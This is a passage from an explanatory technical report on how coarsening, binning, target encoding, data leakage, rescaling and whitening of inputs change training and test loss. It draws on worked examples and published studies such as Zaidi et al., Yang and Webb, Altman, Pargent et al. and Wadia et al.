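The formulas for the two models show that one-hot bins produce the 2024 pattern, a lower training loss and a higher test loss, if the variance they add is larger than the absolute difference between the models' squared biases. With 100 examples, ten bins add 0.08 of variance. The squared biases differ by 0.0008 when the true function is the straight line, so the pattern appears, but by 0.180 when it is the sine curve, so it doesn't.

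With only 40 examples, however, the pattern appears for the sine curve too. The line has a training loss of 1.146 and a test loss of 1.246, while the bins have 0.766 and 1.266. The bins can still match the shape of the curve much better, which lowers their test loss by 0.180, but with only four examples to estimate each bin's height, the added variance raises it by 8/40, or 0.2. Above about 45 examples, the bins have the lower test loss.

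### Linear classifiers on real data

Real datasets show a similar dependence on sample size. *On the Effectiveness of Discretizing Quantitative Attributes in Linear Classifiers* (Zaidi, Du and Webb, 2017) tested three linear classifiers on 52 datasets of 178 to 11 million examples: logistic regression, a support vector classifier and a neural network with no hidden layers. Each ran on raw features scaled to between 0 and 1, and on binned features with a separate weight for each bin. The table counts the datasets on which binning lowered or raised the error rate on held-out data.

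| Classifier | 24 large datasets: lower | 24 large datasets: higher | 28 smaller datasets: lower | 28 smaller datasets: higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22 | 2 | 13 | 14 |
| Support vector classifier | 22 | 2 | 17 | 10 |
| Network with no hidden layers | 23 | 1 | 18 | 9 |

(Each classifier had one tie among the smaller datasets.)

With at least 100,000 examples, binning almost always helped. On the smaller datasets, none of the three differences was statistically significant, though Zaidi and colleagues note that logistic regression's gains from binning tended to be much larger than its losses.

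They also measured bias and variance, and found that binning tended to lower the bias and raise the variance, as in the worked example. They measured these only on the smaller datasets because their software was too slow for the large ones. They explain the large-dataset results by suggesting that plentiful data keep the variance small enough for the lower bias to reduce the total error. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

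Zaidi and colleagues plot training curves for nine datasets, on which binned logistic regression reached a much lower training loss than the raw version, in fewer steps. They report a similar trend on all the others, and credit the lower training loss for binned logistic regression's better accuracy. But if the trend holds on all the datasets, binning lowered the training loss while raising the error rate on new data in 14 of the 28 smaller ones. That is very close to what Ibias and colleagues saw, except that it concerns error rate rather than test loss.

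Their binning method used the training labels to choose cut-points, which may have lowered the training loss further. But the extra weights alone could have a large effect. For example, a two-class logistic regression on the raw features of Sonar, which was not among their datasets, has 61 weights. Ten one-hot bins per feature would give it 541 independent weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of its 208 examples.

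However, one-hot bins add flexibility only within each feature. Zaidi and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial problems. In the first, an example is positive only if both features are high, and a linear classifier can solve it after binning. In the second, an example is positive if exactly one of the two features is high. Binning doesn't help there because the model still only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as in Dehghani's example of matching inputs.

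In a preliminary experiment, Zaidi and colleagues gave the classifiers both the raw and the binned features. This lowered the bias slightly but did not reduce the error compared with using the binned features alone. The information that binning removed seems to have been of little use to these linear models.

A much smaller demonstration, scikit-learn's *Feature discretization*, shows that the benefit depends on how the classes are arranged. It uses three artificial datasets, each with 50 training and 50 test examples, and divides each feature into five to seven one-hot bins. When one class forms a ring around the other, binning raises the test accuracy of logistic regression from 40% to 82%. When a straight line separates the classes almost perfectly, accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, a difference of only two test examples. On two interlocking crescents, accuracy stays at 86%, although the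 accompanying text describes a large improvement there too.

### Bin size in naive Bayes

*Discretization for naive-Bayes learning* (Yang and Webb, 2008) varies only the bins for a simple classifier, which is the easiest way to see the effect of bin size.

Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying the class's overall frequency by how often each of the example's feature values occurs within that class. This treats the features as independent given the class. With two classes and binned features, taking logarithms turns this into a linear model with one weight per bin. The weights come from counting training examples rather than from minimising a loss.

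Yang and Webb describe the trade-off in terms of *decision boundaries*, where the most probable class changes. If a boundary falls inside a bin, the classifier must give the same answer on both sides and will be wrong on one of them. Narrow bins limit this error, but they contain fewer examples, so the frequencies estimated from them are less reliable. With several features, the boundary for one feature depends on the values of the others, so no fixed set of cut-points suits every example.

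They propose two rules. The first, from Yang and Webb's earlier paper *Proportional K-Interval Discretization for Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (2001), sets both the number of bins and the number of examples per bin to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the total number of examples. The second puts 30 examples in each bin, however many bins that takes. For 900 examples, both rules give 30 bins. For 90,000, the square-root rule gives 300 bins and the fixed-size rule gives 3,000.

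The cube-root formula, with a slope and noise variance of 1, would give only 25 bins for 90,000 examples. Part of the difference is that the formula minimises squared error, while Yang and Webb count classification mistakes. With two classes, if the more likely class has a true probability of 0.81, an estimate can be almost 0.31 too low without changing the predicted class. At a true probability of 0.51, the margin is only 0.01. Many poor estimates therefore don't reduce accuracy, though they would still raise a squared-error or cross-entropy loss.

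Yang and Webb tested the rules on 29 datasets with between 57 and 581,012 examples, including Sonar and Ionosphere. Compared with ten equally filled bins, the square-root rule made fewer mistakes on 22 datasets and more on 6. Its bias was lower on 23 datasets and higher on 3, but its variance was lower on only 6 and higher on 17. The fixed-size rule made fewer mistakes than ten bins on 19 datasets and more on 8. Both rules consistently did better than ten bins on the large datasets, but the square-root rule tended to have high variance on small ones.

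Yang and Webb also varied the fixed bin size from 10 to 100 examples. Bias was higher with 100 examples per bin than with 10 on 27 of the 29 datasets, and variance was lower on 22. Since only the bin size changed, this is good evidence that finer bins reduce bias and increase variance in real data. They did not report training loss, so the experiment doesn't show how bin size affects it.

### Does this apply to neural networks?

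This applies less directly to a network with hidden layers, which can already represent curves and steep steps. On Sonar, ten one-hot bins per feature would increase the 2024 network's weights from 12,451 to 66,451, but the network almost certainly had enough to fit every label already. The formula $k/n$ isn't useful here, since it would give a variance far above 1 for the network with or without binning. The result depends on which of the many possible fits training finds. If the 2024 study used ordinal coding for its deciles, binning did not change the number of weights.

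On Higgs, coarsening could still have let the network represent functions that it couldn't represent with raw inputs. A simple network of this kind needs about two units to imitate one cut-point, one to start a steep rise and one to end it. Splitting 28 features into deciles creates 252 cut-points, while the network's first layer has 100 units. Later layers can add more bends, but a network given the deciles directly can use all its layers for the rest of the task. This could lower the training loss even with ordinal coding, but nobody has tested whether it did.

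*Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (2026) compares simple and flexible models on the same mortgage records, converted into 127 yes-or-no inputs by one-hot binning. The conversion raised logistic regression's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of the nonlinear digital models by 7.7 to 8.4 points, and that of a model designed for an analog optical computer by 5.2 points.

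With the binned inputs, four nonlinear models all had accuracies between 89.4% and 89.6%. They also made more similar mistakes. Of the examples that the optical model or XGBoost (a system of boosted decision trees) got wrong, the share that both got wrong rose from 35% to 83%. These models were probably already flexible enough to use the details that binning removed, and without those details they all reached the same limit. That fits the higher test loss in the 2024 study. But the mortgage comparison covers only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether binning also made the training data easier to fit.

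Input coding can affect a network's results even if it barely changes what the network can represent. *Does Configuration Encoding Matter in Learning Software Performance?* (2022) compared codings for predicting how fast software runs under different settings. For neural networks, one-hot coding was more accurate than either of two integer codings on three of five software systems, tied on one and did worse on one. Linear models did better with integers. The inputs were software settings rather than binned measurements, so the comparison shows the effect of coding without any loss of information.

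Some newer networks learn a separate list of numbers for each bin, which is equivalent to one-hot coding the bins and then applying a layer of weights. *DNAMite* (2024) introduces such a network for predicting survival times. It suggests that binning helps because the network can learn a distinct response to each range of values, which is much harder with a continuous input. If so, binning helps networks by making functions easier to learn rather than by increasing the range of functions they can represent.

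## What goes wrong when the labels choose the categories?

If someone uses the training labels to choose the bins, chance patterns in those labels become part of the input before the network starts training. The network can then fit these patterns easily, which lowers training loss, but new data don't share them, so test loss rises.

In *label-fitted coarsening*, the training labels determine the cut-points or codes. The ROC cuts in the 2024 study are one example. Another is *target encoding*, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its training examples.

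### The best cut through pure noise

A ROC cut can gain accuracy by chance, even on a feature made of random numbers. With 208 training examples (the size of the whole Sonar dataset) in two equal classes, a cut on such a feature has a balanced accuracy of 50% on average if it is fixed in advance. The ROC method instead tries every cut and keeps the one with the largest $|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$.

Sort the examples by the feature's value and go through them from lowest to highest. Each example from the first class raises $F_1-F_2$ by 1/104, and each example from the second class lowers it by 1/104. The difference starts and ends at zero but wanders in between, and the ROC cut falls where it is furthest from zero. Statisticians call this greatest distance the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For large samples with $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples in the two classes, its average is about

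$$0.869\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

With 104 examples in each class, that is 0.12, so a feature that carries no information has an average balanced accuracy of ½(1 + 0.12), or 56%.

Suppose there are 60 such features, as many as Sonar has, and each one votes for the class that is more common on the example's side of the cut. Each vote is right on a training example with probability 0.56. If the features are independent, the number of correct votes has a mean of 60 × 0.56 = 33.6 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60\times0.56\times0.44}=3.8$. The mean is almost one standard deviation above 30, the number that would make a tie, so the majority vote is right on roughly 82% of the training examples, with ties broken at random. On new data, each feature is right half the time, so the majority vote is also right only half the time.

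The table repeats the calculation for noise features, using the dimensions of the five datasets in the 2024 network experiments. The calculation assumes classes of equal size, independent features and no held-out examples.

| Same size as | Examples | Features | Training accuracy, one feature | Training accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 56% | 82% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 55% | 70% |
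| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | 54% | 65% |
| Higgs | 100,000 | 28 | 50.3% | 51% |
| Accelerometer | 102,000 | 4 | 50.3% | 50% |

ROC cuts could therefore have contributed to the 2024 result on the three small datasets, but hardly on the two large ones.

The figures for the small datasets are probably too high for real data. Real features carry some information, so the search gains less from chance. They are also often correlated. If the 60 noise features formed ten groups of identical columns, the vote would combine only ten independent features, and its training accuracy would drop to about 64%.

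Choosing the cut-points accounts for only part of the 82%. When every cut is at the median and the training labels are used only to decide which side votes for which class, the result is still 53% per feature and 67% for the vote. A network makes the same decision when it learns the sign of each weight, so it can overfit median cuts too. If the labels are also used to choose the cuts, some of the overfitting happens before the network starts training.

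### "Optimal" cut-points in medicine

Medical statisticians have warned about this kind of search for decades. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, criticises studies that look for the level of a tumour marker that best separates patients who live longer from those who die sooner. The researchers test every possible cut for a difference in survival and report the one with the smallest P-value. (A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the marker had no connection with survival.)

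A 1994 analysis by Altman and three colleagues found that about 40% of useless markers pass the usual 5% threshold under this method. A reported P-value of 0.002 corresponds to a corrected value of about 0.05. In one breast cancer study, Altman's correction for the number of cuts tried raised the P-values of two markers from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher demonstrate the problem in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, using data from 109 breast cancer patients. They shuffled the marker values among the patients 100 times, which destroyed any connection with survival, and searched for the best cut each time. The search produced a statistically significant result in 44 of the 100 shuffled datasets. With a corrected P-value, it did so in 5, the expected number. The uncorrected search also exaggerated the effect, and none of the shuffled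 datasets gave an estimate near zero. Faraggi and Simon's *A simulation study of cross validation* (1996) found that the best cut overstated the relative risk by about 10%.

These studies searched for the cut with the strongest survival difference, not the highest balanced accuracy, so the 40% figure doesn't directly apply to ROC cuts. But both methods try many cuts on the same labels and keep the best one.

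The best cut can also change from sample to sample. *Early-admission serum albumin and hospitalization burden in a selected serial-culture cohort* (2026) uses the same criterion as the ROC cut to find the level of a blood protein that best predicts a heavy hospitalization burden. Among 408 patients, the best cut was 35 grams per litre. When the researchers redrew the sample 2,000 times, they got that cut in only 52.4% of the draws.

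Cutpoints chosen without using the labels avoid this problem. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, recommends fixing the scheme in advance, for example by dividing patients into three groups of equal size.

### Target encoding

Target encoding has a stronger version of the same fault. Suppose the labels are coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and each category has four training examples. The best prediction is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Target encoding replaces each category with the mean of its four labels, and a model that relies on this code will predict that mean.

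The arithmetic is the same as for the averages in one-hot bins. The mean of four labels has a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, which raises the error on new data to 0.3125 and lowers the training error to 0.1875. Four labels can have only five different means, so this also coarsens the input and would reduce thousands of categories to five values.

The damage is worse with cross-entropy, the loss used in the 2024 study. One category in eight has four identical labels by chance, so its code is exactly 0 or 1, and a single new example with the opposite label makes the loss infinite. Even if we add one imaginary example with a label of 0.5 to every category, the average loss is 0.557 nats in training and 0.801 on new data, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5.

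In the extreme case, each category occurs only once, as with customer numbers, and its code is the label itself. *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can predict every training example perfectly from such a column, even if the original feature contains no useful information.

One-hot coding overfits just as much if nothing restrains the weights, because its best-fitting weights are the same category means. The codings differ once training penalises large weights. An example is ridge regression on 10,000 examples in 2,500 categories, with a penalty strength of 10 and the overall mean unpenalised.

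| Coding | Share of the noise kept | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 4/(4 + 10) = 29% | 0.219 | 0.255 |
| Target encoding | 625/(625 + 10) = 98% | 0.188 | 0.311 |

With one-hot coding, each weight depends on only four examples, so the penalty easily outweighs their effect. Target encoding puts the noise from all 2,500 categories into one column, which the model can use with a single weight. All 10,000 examples support that weight, so the penalty barely affects it.

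### Shrinkage

The oldest remedy is to pull each category's code towards the overall mean. If a category has $n$ training examples, $k$ of them positive, and the overall share of positives is $\mu$, the code becomes

$$\frac{k+m\mu}{n+m}.$$

This smoothing is equivalent to adding $m$ imaginary examples with an average label of $\mu$ to each category. With $\mu=0.5$ and $m=10$, a category with four examples, all positive, gets a code of 0.64 instead of 1. The code for a category with 360 positives among 400 examples only drops from 0.90 to 0.89. If a model uses the code directly as its prediction, it makes the same predictions as one-hot coding with a ridge penalty of strength $m$.

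In *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, Hernández (2026) estimated the best value of $m$ from the training data for 24 real features and found values from about 1 to 109. The common default of 20 did significantly worse on held-out data than the estimated value on 15 features, and significantly better on one. More elaborate ways of estimating the codes changed the loss by at most about 0.01 nats. Rare categories can matter even in large datasets. In the advertising logs and book identifiers Hernández studied, 17% to 42% of test examples belonged to categories with at most one training example.

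Hernández scored each code directly as a prediction. When another model receives the code, shrinkage can fail completely. If every category has four examples, shrinkage reduces every code's distance from the mean to the same fraction, such as a half or a quarter, and a linear model can undo this with a larger weight. The training and test errors then return to 0.1875 and 0.3125. In this setting, shrinkage helps only where categories differ in size, because it moves the codes of rare categories more than those of common ones.

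Ranking categories by their shrunken rates can also undo the shrinkage. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a coarsening that calculates a shrunken fraud rate for each category, with $m=30$, and sorts the categories into three to seven tiers. Its data contain 590,540 payment records, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and one column identifies 13,553 kinds of card. A kind of card that appears once, in a fraudulent payment, gets a rate of 6.6%, while one with no fraud gets at most 3.4%, however often it appears. A single label therefore ranks the first kind above every kind with no fraud.

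### Leaving out an example's own label

A more direct remedy is *leave-one-out encoding*, which codes each training example as the mean label of the other examples in its category. If the labels are coin flips, this code is unrelated to the example's own label, so a model that sees only the code should not learn to rely on it.

But the code can reveal the label to a model that can recognise the category from another column. Suppose two of a category's four labels are positive. For a positive example, one of the other three labels is positive, so its code is 1/3. For a negative example, two of the other three are positive, so its code is 2/3. Within any category that has both labels, the positive examples get the lower code. The model can learn this rule and fit the training labels perfectly, but the rule fails on new examples, which all get the same code, 1/2 in this category.

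With a few large categories, the code alone may be enough to reveal an example's label. Ten categories of 1,000 examples produce at most 20 leave-one-out codes, and for most of those codes, all the examples that share the code will have the same label. The two codes within a category differ by 1/999. A decision tree can separate them with a single split, while a neural network would need to learn a very steep function.

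#### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* leaves out a whole group of examples at a time:

1. Divide the training examples at random into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, calculate the category means from the other four folds.
3. Use those means to code the examples in the fold that you left out.
4. Train the model on the resulting codes.
5. Code new examples with the category means from the whole training set.

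In the coin-flip example, cross-fitted codes would have almost no relation to the labels, so a linear model trained on them would give the code a weight near zero, and its training and test errors would both be about 0.25. The codes are still as noisy as before, but cross-fitting makes that noise show up in the training data.

When all of a category's examples fall in different folds, cross-fitting gives the same codes as leave-one-out encoding, so it is safer to leave the original category out of the model's inputs. *TabPrep* (2026), a system for preparing tabular data, uses cross-fitted target encoding for features with many categories and drops the original columns by default.

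#### Ordered statistics

CatBoost, a widely used system of boosted decision trees, puts the training examples in a random order and codes each one from the examples before it. It also shrinks the codes towards the overall mean and averages over several random orders. Bayer and Zouzias, who won a prediction contest with CatBoost, describe the method in *Team voyTECH* (2020).

Suppose a category's labels appear in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, with $\mu=0.5$ and $m=1$. The first example has no predecessors, so its code is 0.5. The second follows one positive label and gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The third gets (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, and the fourth gets (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. A new example gets (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

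Each example's code is computed without using its own label, and positive examples no longer share one code that differs from the negatives' by a fixed amount. However, examples early in the order get codes based on very little data, which is why averaging over several orders helps.

### How well do the remedies work?

In the broadest comparison, Pargent and colleagues tested seven ways of coding categories on 24 datasets with between 736 and 1.2 million examples. Each dataset's most varied feature had anywhere from 14 to 30,114 categories. They combined each coding with the lasso, random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and support vector machines.

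Target encoding with both shrinkage and five-fold cross-fitting ranked first for every learning method except support vector machines. Using ten folds often didn't improve results further. On the two datasets with the most categories, target encoding overfitted severely without strong regularisation, and shrinkage without cross-fitting was not enough to prevent this.

Pargent and colleagues also tested a coding that uses the labels to merge categories. It fits a decision tree to the labels and treats all categories that end up in the same leaf as one. It was less effective than regularised target encoding, even with the tree's size chosen by cross-validation.

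The advantage did not hold on every dataset. On the 13 datasets with the fewest categories, traditional codings could perform about as well, and on nine of those 13 the choice of coding made no significant difference. None of the five learning methods was a neural network, so the ranking may not apply to networks like the one in the 2024 study.

Later evidence is mixed. Hernández notes that Matteucci and two colleagues (2023), in a larger benchmark, recommend one-hot and several other codings instead and find that the rankings depend on the choice of datasets. In Hernández's own test of complete models on a single dataset, nearly all versions of target encoding gave indistinguishable results with gradient boosting. The case for cross-fitting is strong when categories are rare, but no coding is clearly best in general.

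### When the test labels help too

So far, the codes have used only training labels, so the test loss has shown the damage. Calculating the codes from the whole dataset before splitting off the test set would hide it, because each test label would then be part of its own code. In the coin-flip example, with four examples per category in the whole dataset, the test error would be 0.1875, the same as the training error, while the error on new data would still be 0.3125.

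*Leakage* is information that reaches a model in training or evaluation but would not be available when the model is used. Both mistakes are leakage, but the test loss rises when a training label leaks into its own code and falls when test labels leak into the test codes. The second mistake therefore can't explain the higher test loss in the 2024 study, where the cut-points were in any case computed from the training data alone.

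*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky et al., 2023) cites a study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal retracted the study because its method of selecting features was prone to leakage.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured the effect on the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

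| Step performed on the whole dataset | Change in test AUC, Sharma | Change in test AUC, Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Binning | – | +0.0004 |
| Rescaling | −0.0001 | 0.000 |

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a meaningless category column to eight datasets, with about five examples per category, and trained three kinds of model. Leaky target encoding raised the AUC on all eight datasets, by 0.0001 to 0.098, and lowered the average test cross-entropy by 0.075 nats. The effect depended heavily on category size. For logistic regression, the AUC rose by 0.059 with two examples per category and by 0.006 with 50.

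Sharma's comparison may overstate the inflation. The leak-free version trained on leave-one-out codes, which can mislead a model in a different way, so part of the difference could come from an unusually poor baseline.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used real categories from a much larger collection of datasets. Target encoding on the whole dataset raised the AUC in 80% of the 1,208 datasets that had categorical features. This result's agreement with Sharma's average is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the average depends on the category size Sharma chose.

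Individual cases can be far worse. In an artificial example from Korkmaz's *bioLeak* (2026), 40 people each have three measurements, and the original features are mostly noise. Adding each person's mean label, calculated from all the data, raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. Korkmaz had kept each person's measurements together when splitting the data, but this didn't prevent the leak because the new column had been calculated partly from the test labels.

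### Preprocessing without labels

Calculating deciles or equal-width bins before splitting the data can bias the test score, even though neither uses the labels and many statisticians consider this safe. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) explain why in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. If the test inputs help to determine the preprocessing, the processed test examples no longer have the same distribution as processed new examples. The test score can then be too good or too bad, depending on the data, the model and the sample sizes. One of their examples is merging rare categories, which is a form of coarsening.

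Researchers often preprocess the whole dataset before cross-validation. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation to assess predictions, and seven of them had done this. One of the seven had cut a continuous variable at its percentiles.

Roth's results suggest the harm from binning is usually tiny. The average change of 0.0004 comes from logistic regression on 1,063 datasets and is well below the variation Roth saw from changing a random seed. This is compatible with Moscovich and Rosset's point that the bias can be large in particular settings, especially with few examples and many features.

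The correct procedure takes little extra work. Moscovich and Rosset recommend learning the preprocessing from the training examples alone, fitting the model to the processed training examples, and then applying both unchanged to the test examples. In cross-validation, these steps have to be repeated for every split. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes an exception. If a model only has to make predictions for one fixed set of examples whose inputs are already known, it can be legitimate to use those inputs in training, but not the examples' labels.

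## How does preprocessing change what gradient descent learns?

Rescaling a network's inputs removes no information, but it changes the order in which gradient descent fits the patterns they contain. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, rescaling can lower the training loss and raise the test loss, even if the model has no extra weights and the preprocessing doesn't use the labels.

### Why some directions take longer to learn

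Take a linear model with uncorrelated features, each centred on zero, and let the loss be half the average squared error. If a feature has variance $v$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error in that feature's weight by

$$1-\eta v.$$

Suppose there are two features, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 1. The error in the first weight disappears in one step. The error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step, so 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of it remains after 100 steps. If both features had a variance of 1, both errors would disappear in one step. A larger step size would help little, because above 2 the error in the first weight would grow with every step.

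Correlation between features has the same effect, even when their variances are equal. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, gradient descent behaves as if it had two uncorrelated inputs, one proportional to the features' sum and the other to their difference. These inputs have variances of 1.98 and 0.02, so the model learns what the features share about 100 times faster than what distinguishes them.

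### When slow learning protects the model

If the small-variance directions contain mostly noise, learning them slowly is an advantage. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 21 uncorrelated directions. One direction has a variance of 1 and determines the label, apart from noise with a variance of 1. The other 20 each have a variance of 0.01 and are unrelated to the label. The weights start at zero, the step size is 1, and the test loss uses new labels at the same inputs. The table gives the expected squared error with and without rescaling every direction to a variance of 1.

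| Steps | Original scales: training | Original scales: test | Equal scales: training | Equal scales: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.924 | 1.017 | 0.790 | 1.210 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 1.090 | 0.790 | 1.210 |
| 1,000 | 0.790 | 1.210 | 0.790 | 1.210 |

After 20 or 100 steps, the rescaled model has the lower training loss and the higher test loss, as in the 2024 study. Both models can represent the same functions and receive the same information, but the rescaled model has already finished fitting the noise. By 1,000 steps, the other model has fit it too.

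Rescaling can lower both losses if the 20 small directions help predict the labels. If together they account for a further 2 units of variance in the labels, the original scales give a training loss of 1.085 and a test loss of 1.358 after 100 steps, while equal scales still give 0.790 and 1.210.

Some methods exploit the fact that gradient descent learns some directions slowly. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) proposes stopping gradient descent when the validation error is lowest, which limits the contribution of small-variance directions. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) fitted the proton's internal structure and found that the directions the data constrained poorly were slow to learn and contributed most to the variance. The theory is less complete for logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent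 for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that stopping early can help there too, but its bounds do not give the exact trade-off between bias and variance.

### What whitening does

*Whitening* is a linear transformation that removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. It usually speeds up training. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) show in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening can also reduce or destroy a model's ability to generalise.

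Their main theorem covers models with a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights favour no direction. When such a model is trained with plain or stochastic gradient descent, its predictions on test examples depend on the inputs only through a matrix of similarities. Each entry is the dot product of two examples, found by multiplying their values feature by feature and adding the results. The theorem holds for any loss and any arrangement of later layers.

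The proof has two steps. First, the starting weights favour no direction, so rotating all the inputs together would not change the distribution of the first layer's outputs. That distribution therefore depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them, which their dot products determine. Second, each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights, which changes the layer's output for any example by multiples of that example's dot products with the training inputs. The later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so the model can use only the similarity matrix and the training labels.

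When a dataset has at least as many features as examples, whitening removes all information about how similar the examples are to each other. For instance, the examples (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are very similar, with a dot product of 0.9, but whitening can turn them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0. With more examples, whitening still gives each one a length of 1 and puts it at right angles to all the others, so every dataset with the same number of examples ends up with the same similarity matrix.

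Whitening calculated from the training and test inputs together also puts the test examples at right angles to the training examples, and the model's predictions then contain no information about the true test labels. Whitening calculated from the training inputs alone leaves some similarity between the test and training examples. The model can then interpolate between training examples, but it generalises much less well than it could have.

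This can happen without any loss of input information. In the two-example case, another linear transformation turns (0, 1) back into (0.9, 0.1). The whitened inputs have the same mutual information with the labels as the original inputs, and a first layer with suitable weights could undo the whitening. But gradient descent from random weights cannot determine which weights would do so.

When a dataset has more examples than features, whitening removes only part of the usable information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to determine the distribution of the model's predictions. For a dataset the size of Sonar, with 208 examples and 60 features, their formulas give 10,710 numbers before whitening and at most 8,880 after. They expect whitening to have a minimal effect when examples greatly outnumber features, as in the accelerometer data.

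### The whitening experiments

The group tested these predictions mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For linear models, they first passed the images through an untrained network to produce 512 features. They trained on between 128 and 5,120 examples and measured the test error when the validation error was lowest. Models trained on whitened data learned faster, but their best test performance was always worse. With enough training, the two kinds of model became indistinguishable, as in the last row of the table above.

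Fully connected networks trained on the 3,072 pixel values of each image did no better than chance when the whitening calculation included the test images and the dataset had fewer examples than pixel values. On MNIST's handwritten digits, test accuracy stayed at chance until the dataset had more than 276 examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in only about 276 independent directions.

Even with more than ten times as many CIFAR-10 examples as features, networks trained on whitened images did about 20% worse than those trained on unwhitened images. Training stopped at a fixed training accuracy, so longer training can't explain the gap. On large datasets, the networks trained on whitened images reached that accuracy in only about a hundredth as many passes through the data.

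In another experiment, the group left the images unwhitened and changed the training method. *Second-order* methods use the curvature of the loss to rescale each training step, which for a linear model with squared error is equivalent to whitening the data. A small convolutional network trained with one such method, Gauss–Newton, had a lower training loss but a higher test loss than the same network trained with gradient descent, which matches the 2024 pattern.

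Wadia and colleagues largely removed the problem by regularising Gauss–Newton, blending it with gradient descent. The blend was controlled by a setting from 0 (pure Gauss–Newton) to 1 (pure gradient descent). On 10,240 images, every blend reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent, and some with a setting of about 0.5 also had a lower test loss. Blending equalises the speed of learning across high-curvature directions but leaves low-curvature directions slow. They suggest that ignoring differences in scale among the leading directions helped on this dataset.

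### It depends on where the signal is

In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025), whitening can harm or help. The paper extends the similarity theorem to *preconditioning*, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix before taking a step. It uses a power $p$ of the inputs' covariance matrix. Setting $p=0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and $p=-1$ has the same effect as whitening. When $p$ is below −1, the network learns the directions with the smallest variance fastest.

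Yoshida and Nitanda trained a network with one hidden layer on 200 examples with ten features and noisy labels. When the signal lay in a single direction with 100 times the variance of the other nine, ordinary gradient descent did best, and test error rose as $p$ became more negative. When that direction instead had a hundredth of the variance of the others, the order reversed. Both effects grew as the labels became noisier. These results also held when they compared the networks at the same training loss, so the preconditioner affected which function the network learned as well as how quickly.

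In practice, these differences may be small. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) compared two whitening-based optimisers to Adam, a popular method related to RMSprop, on language modelling and image colouring, and found no consistent advantage for the whitening-based optimisers.

Slow learning doesn't always protect a model from noise, either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cat and 2,800 dog pictures with correct labels, plus 1,400 car pictures with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, that error was lowest after the network had memorised all the cars. The 2024 network is fully connected and has only three hidden layers, so it is more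 like the smaller or shallower networks. But on Sonar it has about 60 weights per example, and nobody has run this test on tables of measurements.

#### Can tuning undo a change of scale?

A single step size can compensate when preprocessing scales every feature by the same factor, but not when it scales some features more than others. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, proves this for a model with two yes-or-no features, a common one that is "yes" half the time and a rare one. If the rare feature is "yes" 2% of the time, its variance is 0.02 instead of 0.25, and the model learns its effect about 13 times more slowly. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the model learn both effects at the same speed, but it also makes the rare feature's weight noisier.

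Larsson compared training with and without rescaling, giving each version its own best step size and stopping time. The dataset was small enough that the rare feature was expected to be "yes" only one to four times. On examples where it was "yes", rescaling lowered the error when the rare feature had most of the signal and raised it when the common feature did. Choosing the best model on validation data after training could reverse the order. In one setting, rescaling lowered the error from 0.241 to 0.136 without this selection, but raised it from 0.027 to 0.034 with it.

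Unlike a cut at the median, a ROC cut can produce this kind of rare feature, because it can fall anywhere in the original feature's range and leave, for example, only 2% of the examples on one side.

### Did the coarsened networks train further?

Binning also changes the scale of features. The table shows how much for a few codings, assuming that the bins are equally filled.

| Input | Variance | Relative to first row |
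|---|---|---|
| Raw, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Raw, nearly all values within a tenth of the range | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| One cut at the median, coded 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
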